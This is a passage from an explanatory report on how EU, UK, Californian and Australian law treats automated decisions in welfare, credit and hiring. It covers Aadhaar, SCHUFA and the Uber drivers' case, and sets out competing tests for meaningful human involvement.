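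A lack of skills is only one obstacle. A person also needs a device, a connection, accepted identification and a form that allows for her circumstances. An unsuitable form can stop anyone. For example, a cleaner whose two employers merged in March may find that the website requires exactly one current employer and has no space to explain.

### Aadhaar and the ration shop

The best evidence of what a compulsory digital identity check can do to people who depend on the state comes from India. Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and more than a billion people have one. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 lets authorities demand it from people who claim publicly funded benefits.

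In September 2018 the Indian Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar identity system in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. By four votes to one, the judges upheld its use for welfare benefits and income tax. They struck down the rules that made people link their Aadhaar number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and stopped private companies from demanding it under the Aadhaar Act. Schools could not make it a condition of admission. The majority knew that fingerprint checks sometimes fail, including for manual workers and old people. It accepted the government's assurance that no deserving person would go without benefits as a result, and said that people should be able to prove their identity in another way. Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. In 2019 Parliament partly restored private use by letting banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who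 volunteer it.

In its compromise, the Court assumed that officials could keep the check and still protect the people who failed it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied whether this happened in India's largest welfare programme, which sells heavily subsidised food through local ration shops. They worked in Jharkhand, a poor eastern state that was installing machines to check customers' fingerprints before each sale. They randomised the order in which 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the checks. The first 87 subdistricts to get the machines were compared with the other 45 until those got them too.

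On their own, the fingerprint checks did not measurably reduce leakage, the gap between the food the government supplied and the food that reached beneficiaries. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme lost about 10% of the value of their benefits. The checks were intended to fight corruption, but a dealer could still give a customer less rice than she was due, because her fingerprint proved only that she had come to the shop.

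The state then began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer's records showed unsold stock, the state sent him less the next month. Leakage fell sharply. But some dealers no longer had the grain listed in their records, and their customers bore part of the shortfall. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

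The evidence on this second stage is weaker than on the first, because the state did not randomise it and other things may have changed at the same time. The numbers also do not transfer directly to a European city, where people rarely have to go through a rice dealer to claim benefits. The study still gives strong reason to doubt the assumption behind the Court's compromise. These reforms mostly came before the judgment, but people lost their food even though the Act already required authorities to offer those without a number some other means of identification.

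### The case for an offline route

The European Declaration contains a commitment to online access to key public services but no right to an offline route. Such a right would let people identify themselves, file documents and make claims in person, by post or by telephone. The Declaration's preamble only leaves existing policies on offline access unchanged.

Some national and local law goes further. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on a requirement that foreigners apply for certain residence permits online. It held that the government may make an online procedure compulsory only if people keep normal access to the service and can effectively exercise their rights. For residence permits, the government had to help applicants and provide another route for those who still could not use the website. A year later, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva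 added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution, which includes a right to an offline life. The French ruling is narrower but probably more useful to a claimant, since it specifies what an authority must provide and for whom.

Opponents of a general right have two serious arguments. The first is cost. A counter needs staff and a building however few people visit, so each visit costs more as more people go online, and that money could otherwise be spent on benefits. The second is fraud. If identity checks are strong online and weak on paper, fraudsters will use paper. The people harmed by fraud are often poor themselves, as in Jharkhand, where the leaked grain was food that other people were entitled to.

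The fraud argument is weaker than it looks, because officials can also check identity offline, by comparing a face with a passport or visiting a claimant who cannot travel. The Jharkhand results also suggest that the value of a check depends on the kind of fraud involved. Identity checks are good at catching people who pretend to be somebody else, but they are little use against a dealer who hands out less than people are owed, or a claimant who gives her real name and a false income.

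The objection about cost is harder to answer, and it does justify limits. Companies can reasonably be expected to file online, and Latvia seems to be taking roughly this approach: Ozols promised that in-person services would continue for residents, though perhaps not for businesses. Authorities can also share counters, as Latvia does in its network of joint service centres. But when an agency closes a counter, some of the work moves to claimants, their children and local library staff, so the overall saving is smaller than the agency's. A fair comparison would include their time and the benefits that people fail to claim.

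Even people who are happy to deal with the state online need an offline route, because digital identity can fail. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and that November the government suspended the affected cards' certificates until their holders updated them. Many people could switch to a phone-based identity, but a country without in-person services would have had little to offer those who could not.

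The case for an offline route is strong for food, housing and the right to stay in a country, and "voluntary" should mean that people can refuse the app without losing money or time. The offline route also has to give people access to someone who can get the record corrected, because a clerk who can only type the cleaner's details into the same website will get the same score of 87.

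## What a person can demand when software decides

The cleaner in the housing case has a refusal letter and nine days before her rent is due. If the law treats her refusal as automated, EU rules let her find out that software made the decision, get an explanation, give her side, have a person review the decision and contest it. These rights help her only after the agency has used the software. EU law also bans some uses of such software in advance, so the refusal may have been unlawful from the start.

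### A ban with three exceptions

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the GDPR's protection against automated decisions as a general prohibition, although Article 22 words it as a right. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that an organisation can break the rule even if nobody invokes it.

The ban covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

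There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

A bank could try to rely on a contract, consent or a law that authorises automated refusals. The housing agency would struggle with the first two, because it has no contract with the cleaner, and consent means little from somebody who needs the money and cannot apply elsewhere. It therefore needs an authorising law, without which an automated refusal would be unlawful even if the score were correct.

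When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that these must include the same three rights.

The ban's great advantage is that it protects people who never complain. But it stops applying once a human has a meaningful part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their staff do.

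### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions.

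The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it made no decision, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

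SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who nearly always follows it. It also creates an awkward problem for companies that sell scores, because whether a score counts as a decision depends on how customers use it, which the seller may not know. One bank may refuse everybody below a certain number, while another treats the same number as one factor among ten.

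The cleaner could try a similar argument by showing that the agency refuses nearly everybody who scores above 70, without having to prove that the official barely looked at her file. But a court might limit SCHUFA to scores from outside suppliers, because the agency calculated her score itself and should be able to explain it, so the loophole that worried the judges does not arise. Her case would be much stronger if the city had bought the score from a contractor.

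### Finding out that software decided

A person can use these rights only if she knows that software is involved in the decision. Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects their data, and they can ask for the information again later under Article 15, the right of access.

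Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, describes a weakness in the duty to tell people about automated decisions. An organisation that believes its staff are sufficiently involved may conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and that it therefore need not mention the software. Official guidelines recommend telling people anyway, but if the organisation ignores them and is wrong about its staff, the people affected can hardly find out.

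Levitina proposes that organisations always disclose automation and explain how much of the decision a person made. This would be easy in the housing case, since the refusal letter could state that software gave the claim a score of 87 and that an official confirmed the result. It would be harder for an organisation that uses many small tools, but limiting the requirement to significant decisions would remove much of the burden.

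Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to inform people when those systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks legislation, the amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 set fixed dates for this right to start.

### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. When the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused, although Dun & Bradstreet had told CK nothing more.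 She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the CJEU what an explanation has to contain.

An expert in Vienna had suggested a long list that included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

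In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to reach an automated decision. They must be able to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

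In such an explanation, the agency might tell the cleaner that her score was 87 because her income in March was €3,100, and that it would have been 41 with half that income. She would see the mistake at once. But if the agency told her only that she would have passed with two more children, she would learn nothing about the March figure and could miss the mistake. Under the ruling, organisations seem to have a good deal of freedom in choosing the comparison.

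The cleaner should therefore also ask for a copy of her data. The CJEU pointed out that the right of access lets people check whether their data are correct. This right and the right to have inaccurate data corrected apply whether or not the decision was automated, and they may be the most useful rights she has against a simple factual error. If the agency insists that its official made a real decision, she may lose the protection of Article 22, but she can still see the wage records and demand that the agency remove the duplicate.

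Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The CJEU ruled out such a general exclusion and required the company to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which must then weigh the interests in the individual case. This stops companies from deciding for themselves how much to keep secret. It also adds another procedure that few people would go through over a phone contract.

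Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person is involved in the decision. It covers significant decisions that deployers base on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

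Article 86 is valuable to the cleaner because she could rely on it despite the official's click. However, a program that only adds up wages by fixed rules may not count as AI. The article also entitles her to an explanation but not to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The main duties for these high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, and it is doubtful how much a claimant can get from the article before then.

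### A second look

Once the cleaner has found the duplicated month, she can use the other three rights in one letter. She would explain that both employers reported the same wages, enclose her payslips, ask for a person to review the case, and contest the refusal. Levitina notes that Article 22 does not specify whether a person must consider such objections, but argues that sending them to another automated system would make no sense.

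The reviewer must look beyond the score and have the power to change the result. But as Levitina observes, claimants cannot influence the quality of the review. Article 22 does not prevent the agency from returning the file to the same official along with forty other files.

Delay is another difficulty. Under the GDPR, organisations normally have a month to respond to such requests, or up to three if a request is complex. Article 22 does not require the agency to pay rent support in the meantime. If the review fails, the cleaner can complain to the data protection authority or sue, but either could take years.

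Benefits law usually lets people appeal a refusal however the agency reached it, which may be quicker for her. A customer turned down by a phone company usually has no such appeal, so Article 22 rights matter more to someone like CK.

Some workers have broader protection. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems support as well as those they take. A delivery rider can therefore ask for a review without first proving that no person was properly involved. The cleaner would benefit from the same rule, since she cannot know how long the official spent on her file.

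### The proposal to change Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify EU data law. The Commission wanted to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and to relax the contract exception so that a company could call automation necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, gives the plan's official references.

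Supporters reasonably argue against reading "necessary" strictly. With enough staff and time, people could make almost any decision that software makes, so under a strict reading the exception would rarely apply. A shop that offers credit at the checkout, for example, can hardly ask customers to wait days for a person to decide.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up the prohibition. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi's policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), also warned that automation could become legally justified simply because a company's business model depends on it. This objection is serious because a company could dismiss its reviewers and then cite their absence as the reason it has to automate.

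National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved away from the Commission's version. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. A second text, explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with limited exceptions but moved the Commission's point about necessity to a recital. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves. Companies could therefore gain much of the flexibility they wanted even though the article kept its old structure.

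That was in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its overall negotiating position on 21 October. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027. It must first settle the 1,840 amendments counted in Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament has a position, so Article 22 still applies in its original form as of December 2026.

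The Omnibus could also make access requests harder. The Commission's proposal would give organisations broader grounds to resist requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for a dispute with an employer. In 2023, Uber and Ola drivers used their access rights to win an order from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that made both companies disclose personal data and information about some of their automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, whose researchers argue that the proposal would make such results harder to achieve.

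The Council's version looks milder. According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance because somebody sends many similar requests purely to cause harm. That should pose little risk to the cleaner, who would ask for her wage records only once.

### Britain's permission with safeguards

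Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed most of the ban by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The British lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

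A British organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides four safeguards. Under the new articles, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, it must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the cleaner lived in Leeds, she could ask for much the same things after a refusal, but she usually couldn't argue that the agency should never have automated the decision.

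Most of the old ban still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. The organisation then needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or legal authority. This could matter a good deal for benefits, because many claims mention an illness or disability, and one medical detail that affects the result could trigger the stricter rule. Ministers can also issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so the scope of these rights could change without a new Act.

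Under the rules for the police, a force can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting a criminal investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected gets a human review without having to ask, though they may never hear about the decision. The cleaner might have gained more from this kind of review than from the right to request one.

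The best argument for the British approach is that a ban achieves little if organisations comply by having an employee press "confirm". If they automate openly and offer a proper review, straightforward claims may go through faster, and staff can focus on disputed ones. But people then have to find and challenge errors themselves, whereas under the European ban an authority can act against an unlawful system even if nobody complains.

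### California's opt-out and Australia's disclosure

California regulates automated decisions as a matter of consumer protection. Its new rules cover for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above $25 million, so they would not apply to a city benefits agency. They would apply if a large letting company used software to reject the cleaner as a tenant. A law firm's guide on Mondaq sets out what these businesses must do from 1 January 2027 when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare.

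The business must give notice before it uses the technology. The notice must explain why the business is using it, how it processes personal information, how much its output influences the decision, and what happens if the person opts out. People can later ask what role the output played in their case and whether anyone reviewed it. The business has 45 days to answer, which may be extended by another 45, and must not retaliate against people who use their rights.

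The opt-out is the most distinctive part because it lets people avoid the software before it makes a mistake. The most important exception applies when people can appeal to a human, so a business that wants to keep everyone in its automated system can offer an appeal instead. An opt-out also forces people to guess whether software or an employee will treat them better.

Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is less demanding but covers more decisions. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose certain uses of software in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that significantly affects somebody's rights or interests. It also applies when a person makes the decision, if the program is "substantially and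 directly related" to it. Organisations cannot avoid the duty by having an official confirm each result, and they may remain responsible for software they bought.

The duty may be most useful inside organisations. Holding Redlich points out that many businesses acquired their tools gradually, as recruiters, marketers and finance staff each chose their own, and may not know where software influences decisions, which they now have to find out. Regulators and journalists can also read the policies and ask questions. The cleaner would benefit less, because few people read a privacy policy after a refusal, and a general statement that the agency uses software to assess claims would not reveal the error in March. The new duty gives individuals no right to an explanation or a human review.

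The main rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Decisions covered | What the organisation must disclose | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, lawful only under an exception | That it automates such decisions, the logic and the consequences | An explanation, a chance to give their side, human intervention, and a way to contest |
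| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Decisions that use listed high-risk AI, even if a person decides | Its use of the system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Same as the GDPR, but generally lawful unless they use sensitive data | Information about the decisions | A chance to give their side, human intervention, and a way to contest |
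| California, from January 2027 | Significant decisions by larger businesses whose technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Notice before use | An opt-out or, often, a human appeal; details of how the business used the technology |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Significant decisions that software makes or substantially and directly informs | A description in the privacy policy | Nothing new |

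### How often people use these rights

There seem to be no good statistics on how often people ask for an explanation or a human review of an automated decision, or how often the result changes. The court cases show that the rights can work for very persistent people. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU did not answer the first question in her case until December 2023. CK won her order in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. The judgments probably help later claimants more than they helped OQ or CK.

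Cases that reach the CJEU are unusually hard, however, and an agency might correct a duplicated month within a week of getting a letter. Even if figures existed, a low number of requests could mean that the software makes few mistakes, or that people do not know about it, find the process too difficult or have given up. This uncertainty matters most for the British approach, which relies on people to use the safeguards. The European ban does not depend on complaints in the same way, but it needs authorities that look for unlawful systems, and the authority in OQ's case rejected her complaint.

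## The legal test for meaningful human involvement

The rules on solely automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved before the decision took effect, so the cleaner's rights under Article 22 of the GDPR depend largely on whether the official's click counts as meaningful involvement.

The test for meaningful human involvement can also decide whether somebody gets an explanation. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to learn the logic behind a decision covers only decisions that software makes alone. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) prefers a broader reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

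An organisation can easily claim that a person was involved in a decision. In Britain, only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of larger firms, reported using automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. It notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that many systems keep a person involved. That may be true, but the figures depend on how firms classify themselves, and the ICO's study of recruitment found that employers often got this wrong.

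Employers in the EU are probably more tempted to exaggerate human involvement than those in Britain, because an EU employer that admits to automating its rejections may have to stop, while a British one usually only has to offer safeguards.

### Token gestures

Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under the guidelines, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. When an organisation assesses the risks of the system, it should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

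This test settles the extreme cases. An employee who approves every result without looking at the file provides only token involvement, while one who investigates the case and reaches her own conclusion is meaningfully involved. The test is much less helpful for an official who reads a file for two minutes and then agrees with the score. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "meaningful". It quotes two legal scholars, Lazcoz and de Hert, who found few court rulings that help define it.

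### Britain's five criteria

The ICO has tried to be more exact. In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it set out five criteria for the person involved. They should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
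- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria to every decision about an individual. An organisation therefore cannot rely on spot checks, because decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. It should also keep a record of what the person did.

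The person also has to step in before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer complains. Those decisions are automated, even if the later review is good. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because neither gives anyone control over the result in a particular case.

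The housing official meets some of the criteria. He could have influenced the result, he had the authority to change it, and he may have had training. But the refusal still counts as automated despite his authority, because he did not assess the claim or take the wage data into account.

Even if the reviewer had been more careful and read the payroll records, he would have seen two reports of wages for March and might have concluded that the cleaner earned both. The payslips would have shown that this was wrong. The fifth criterion in the British draft requires him to consider the data "on which the decision was based", so he could arguably ignore the payslips if the software never used them. Under the European guidelines, he should consider all relevant data, which the AP takes to include information the software did not process. The British draft seems weaker on this point, although the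 ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive and could still expect him to open the payslips.

Organisations may also argue that their software made no decision. Under the draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person does not make its own decision. A shop's payment terminal, for example, rejects types of card that the owner chose not to accept. The housing agency might argue that a manager decided to refuse everyone above 70 and that the software only applied the rule. This ought to fail, because calculating the 87, which has to happen before the rule can be applied, involves evaluating the cleaner's personal data. The argument would be stronger for a program that only compared declared income with a statutory limit.

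These criteria are still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and has promised to publish a final impact assessment with the finished guidance. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The details about spot checks and records could change, but the basic requirement does not depend on the guidance because Parliament put the words "meaningful human involvement" into the law.

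### California's three parts

California has a shorter test in binding regulations that start in January 2027. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making under these rules when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

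The second part is the most demanding. A letting agent who understands a tenant score and has the power to ignore it still fails the test if she looks only at the score. If the rules had applied to a city agency, the words "any other information" would also have required the housing official to open the payslips. But the definition doesn't require a record of the review, so a business could struggle to prove what its reviewer analysed, and a rejected tenant could find it even harder to prove that the reviewer left something out.

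### Dutch questions and an international resolution

By contrast, the AP's paper is for organisations designing a review process, and consists mostly of questions about the reviewers, the software, the working process and the organisation's management. The AP stresses that the paper is not a checklist, because the answers depend on the context. After the consultation, the AP announced the finished version in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

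The questions help identify authority that exists only on paper. In one of the AP's examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager can see at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change anything in the system. In another, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers gives its reviewers the power to approve claims but instructs them not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

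The AP also considers how much time a reviewer has for each decision. Less time makes the review less meaningful, but the AP sets no minimum because a trivial decision needs less time than a serious one. Leaving out a minimum is sensible, but it gives the housing official little to rely on if he tells his manager that forty files are too many.

Earlier Dutch advice closely fits the housing case. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) concluded that an authority may, without a specific law, use software that selects people for checks because they seem risky, if a person then assesses, with meaningful involvement, whether anything should follow. The authority must first investigate the risk of discrimination and reassess it periodically. An answer to parliamentary questions, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, applies this advice to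 the tax, benefits and customs services. Software may select the people whom officials should question or ask for documents, as long as an official handles each case before the person faces any consequences.

Under this approach, the agency could use the score of 87 as a reason to ask the cleaner about her wages in March, but it could not base a refusal on the score unless somebody had considered her answer. This makes use of the software without reducing the official's review to a formality. An investigation can still be a burden, particularly if the agency holds back the rent money while it waits for documents.

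Privacy regulators from many countries have also agreed on a common description of meaningful human oversight. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) lists six considerations: the reviewer's freedom to act, a clear role, knowledge, resources, timing, and how the organisation evaluates the reviewer. For example, the organisation should judge reviewers by their diligence rather than by the results they reach. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution creates no rights for individuals, but regulators may draw on it when they interpret their own laws.

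The resolution accepts that software sometimes makes decisions too quickly, or in too large numbers, for a person to check each one, and suggests that organisations analyse samples instead. It presents sampling as an alternative for situations in which meaningful oversight "may not be possible". On this reading, the resolution is no more lenient than the British draft, because an organisation can follow its advice on sampling and still be making automated decisions under British law.

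| Test | Status in December 2026 | What the person needs to do or have | Timing, checks and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | In use since 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all relevant data | Record the degree and stage of involvement in the risk assessment |
| ICO criteria | Draft | A real assessment, influence, authority, training, and attention to the data behind the decision | Before the decision applies, in every case; no reliance on spot checks; keep a record |
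| California's definition | Binding, with compliance due from January 2027 | Understanding of the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority | No rule on records in the definition |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Practical guidance, finished in July 2025 | Room to consider other factors, understanding of the software, time, and authority that works in practice | Depends on the process; document the policy and monitor it |
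| Global Privacy Assembly | Non-binding resolution | Freedom to act, a clear role, knowledge and resources | Before the effects occur; samples where individual checks are impracticable |

The European, British and Californian tests mostly concern what a person did in a particular case, while the Dutch questions and the international resolution mostly concern the conditions in which people work. An organisation can provide good working conditions and still fail a test of what the person did, for instance if a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time approves files without reading them. The reverse is rarer, because a reviewer with a few seconds per file cannot analyse much. Regulators have good reason to examine both, because working conditions are easier to inspect than an official's reasoning.

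### Green candidates and red candidates

The ICO tested its ideas on recruitment in *Recruitment Rewired*, a report published with the draft guidance. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), more than 30 employers took part voluntarily. They mainly argued that the tools were decision support because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

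A case study in the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes software that rates each candidate green, amber or red. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. But she studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

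The manager has the authority to overturn a red rating and knows what the colours mean. She falls short of the British criteria because she neither assesses the red applications nor takes the answers into account. She would fail the second part of California's test because a glance doesn't count as analysis. She would also fail under the European guidelines, since she hasn't considered the relevant data. A Dutch inspector would probably also ask how many applications she had to handle, and under the international resolution, the employer would be responsible for her workload.

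Her involvement passes every test for the green candidates, as long as she weighs their answers and does not simply invite those with the highest scores. The amber candidates fall into two groups, depending on whether she opened their applications. Three people who apply for the same job on the same morning can therefore have different legal rights, and a rejected amber candidate cannot know which group she was in. An employer also cannot describe its whole recruitment system as decision support, because it has to check what happened to each applicant.

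Managers with hundreds of applications were rejecting many of them after a few seconds long before computers scored candidates, and no rule on automated decisions stopped them. Employers can reasonably ask why the same quick glance should become unlawful, or require special safeguards, just because the manager also saw a colour-coded score.

The rules on automated decisions apply when software effectively makes the decision, and they do not require people to decide carefully. A manager who skims a CV and rejects the applicant for never having managed anybody may be hasty, but she has made the decision herself. If she rejects somebody because the software marked the application red, the software has effectively made the decision. The two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, since both may take five seconds and leave the same entry in the system. One test would be to hide the colours for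 some applications and see whether she still rejects the same people.

The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved for every candidate, or accept that they are automating and provide the legal safeguards. The first option loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. The second is cheaper, but many rejected candidates may not know they can ask for a review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an AP survey in which nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to human intervention.

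The employers in the study volunteered, so it cannot establish how common the problem is. Firms worried about their practices may well have stayed away. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The figure may be imprecise, but it suggests that cases like those of the red candidates are not unusual.

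### Two employees in Kraków

The most informative court case on token human involvement concerns four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal. Uber accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. It said that software had only raised the suspicion, and that two members of a specialist risk team had then investigated each case. According to Uber, its internal rules required them to consider other facts, and both had to agree before it closed an account.

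De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the first court accepted Uber's description of this safeguard and found meaningful human intervention.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this for three of the four drivers. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the decisions. Nor was there evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which places the risk team in Kraków, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before a final decision. (WageIndicator ends by reporting that all the cases involved meaningful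 intervention, which contradicts both its own account of the reasoning and the other two summaries.)

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what people had done in these cases. The Court of Appeal's approach is better, because a company can easily write a good procedure and only the company knows whether its staff followed it. It also shows why the ICO wants records. Notes of what the employees in Kraków had examined, and of cases in which they overruled the software, might have helped Uber's defence succeed. Having two employees added little, because if both just follow the software, they will always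 agree.

The interview is harder to assess. The European guidelines do not require one, and an employee who reads from a script could exercise no more judgment than one who clicks a button. But a conversation can bring out facts that the software lacks. A driver whom Uber suspects of inflating a fare might explain that the police had closed a bridge. In the housing case, a five-minute telephone call would have revealed the takeover in March. The risk is that companies will start holding short calls because a court once found one persuasive.

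The ruling did not bring quick results even for the drivers who won. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the District Court later found Uber had not given two of them the information about their dismissals that the appeal court had ordered.

### The fine of August 2026

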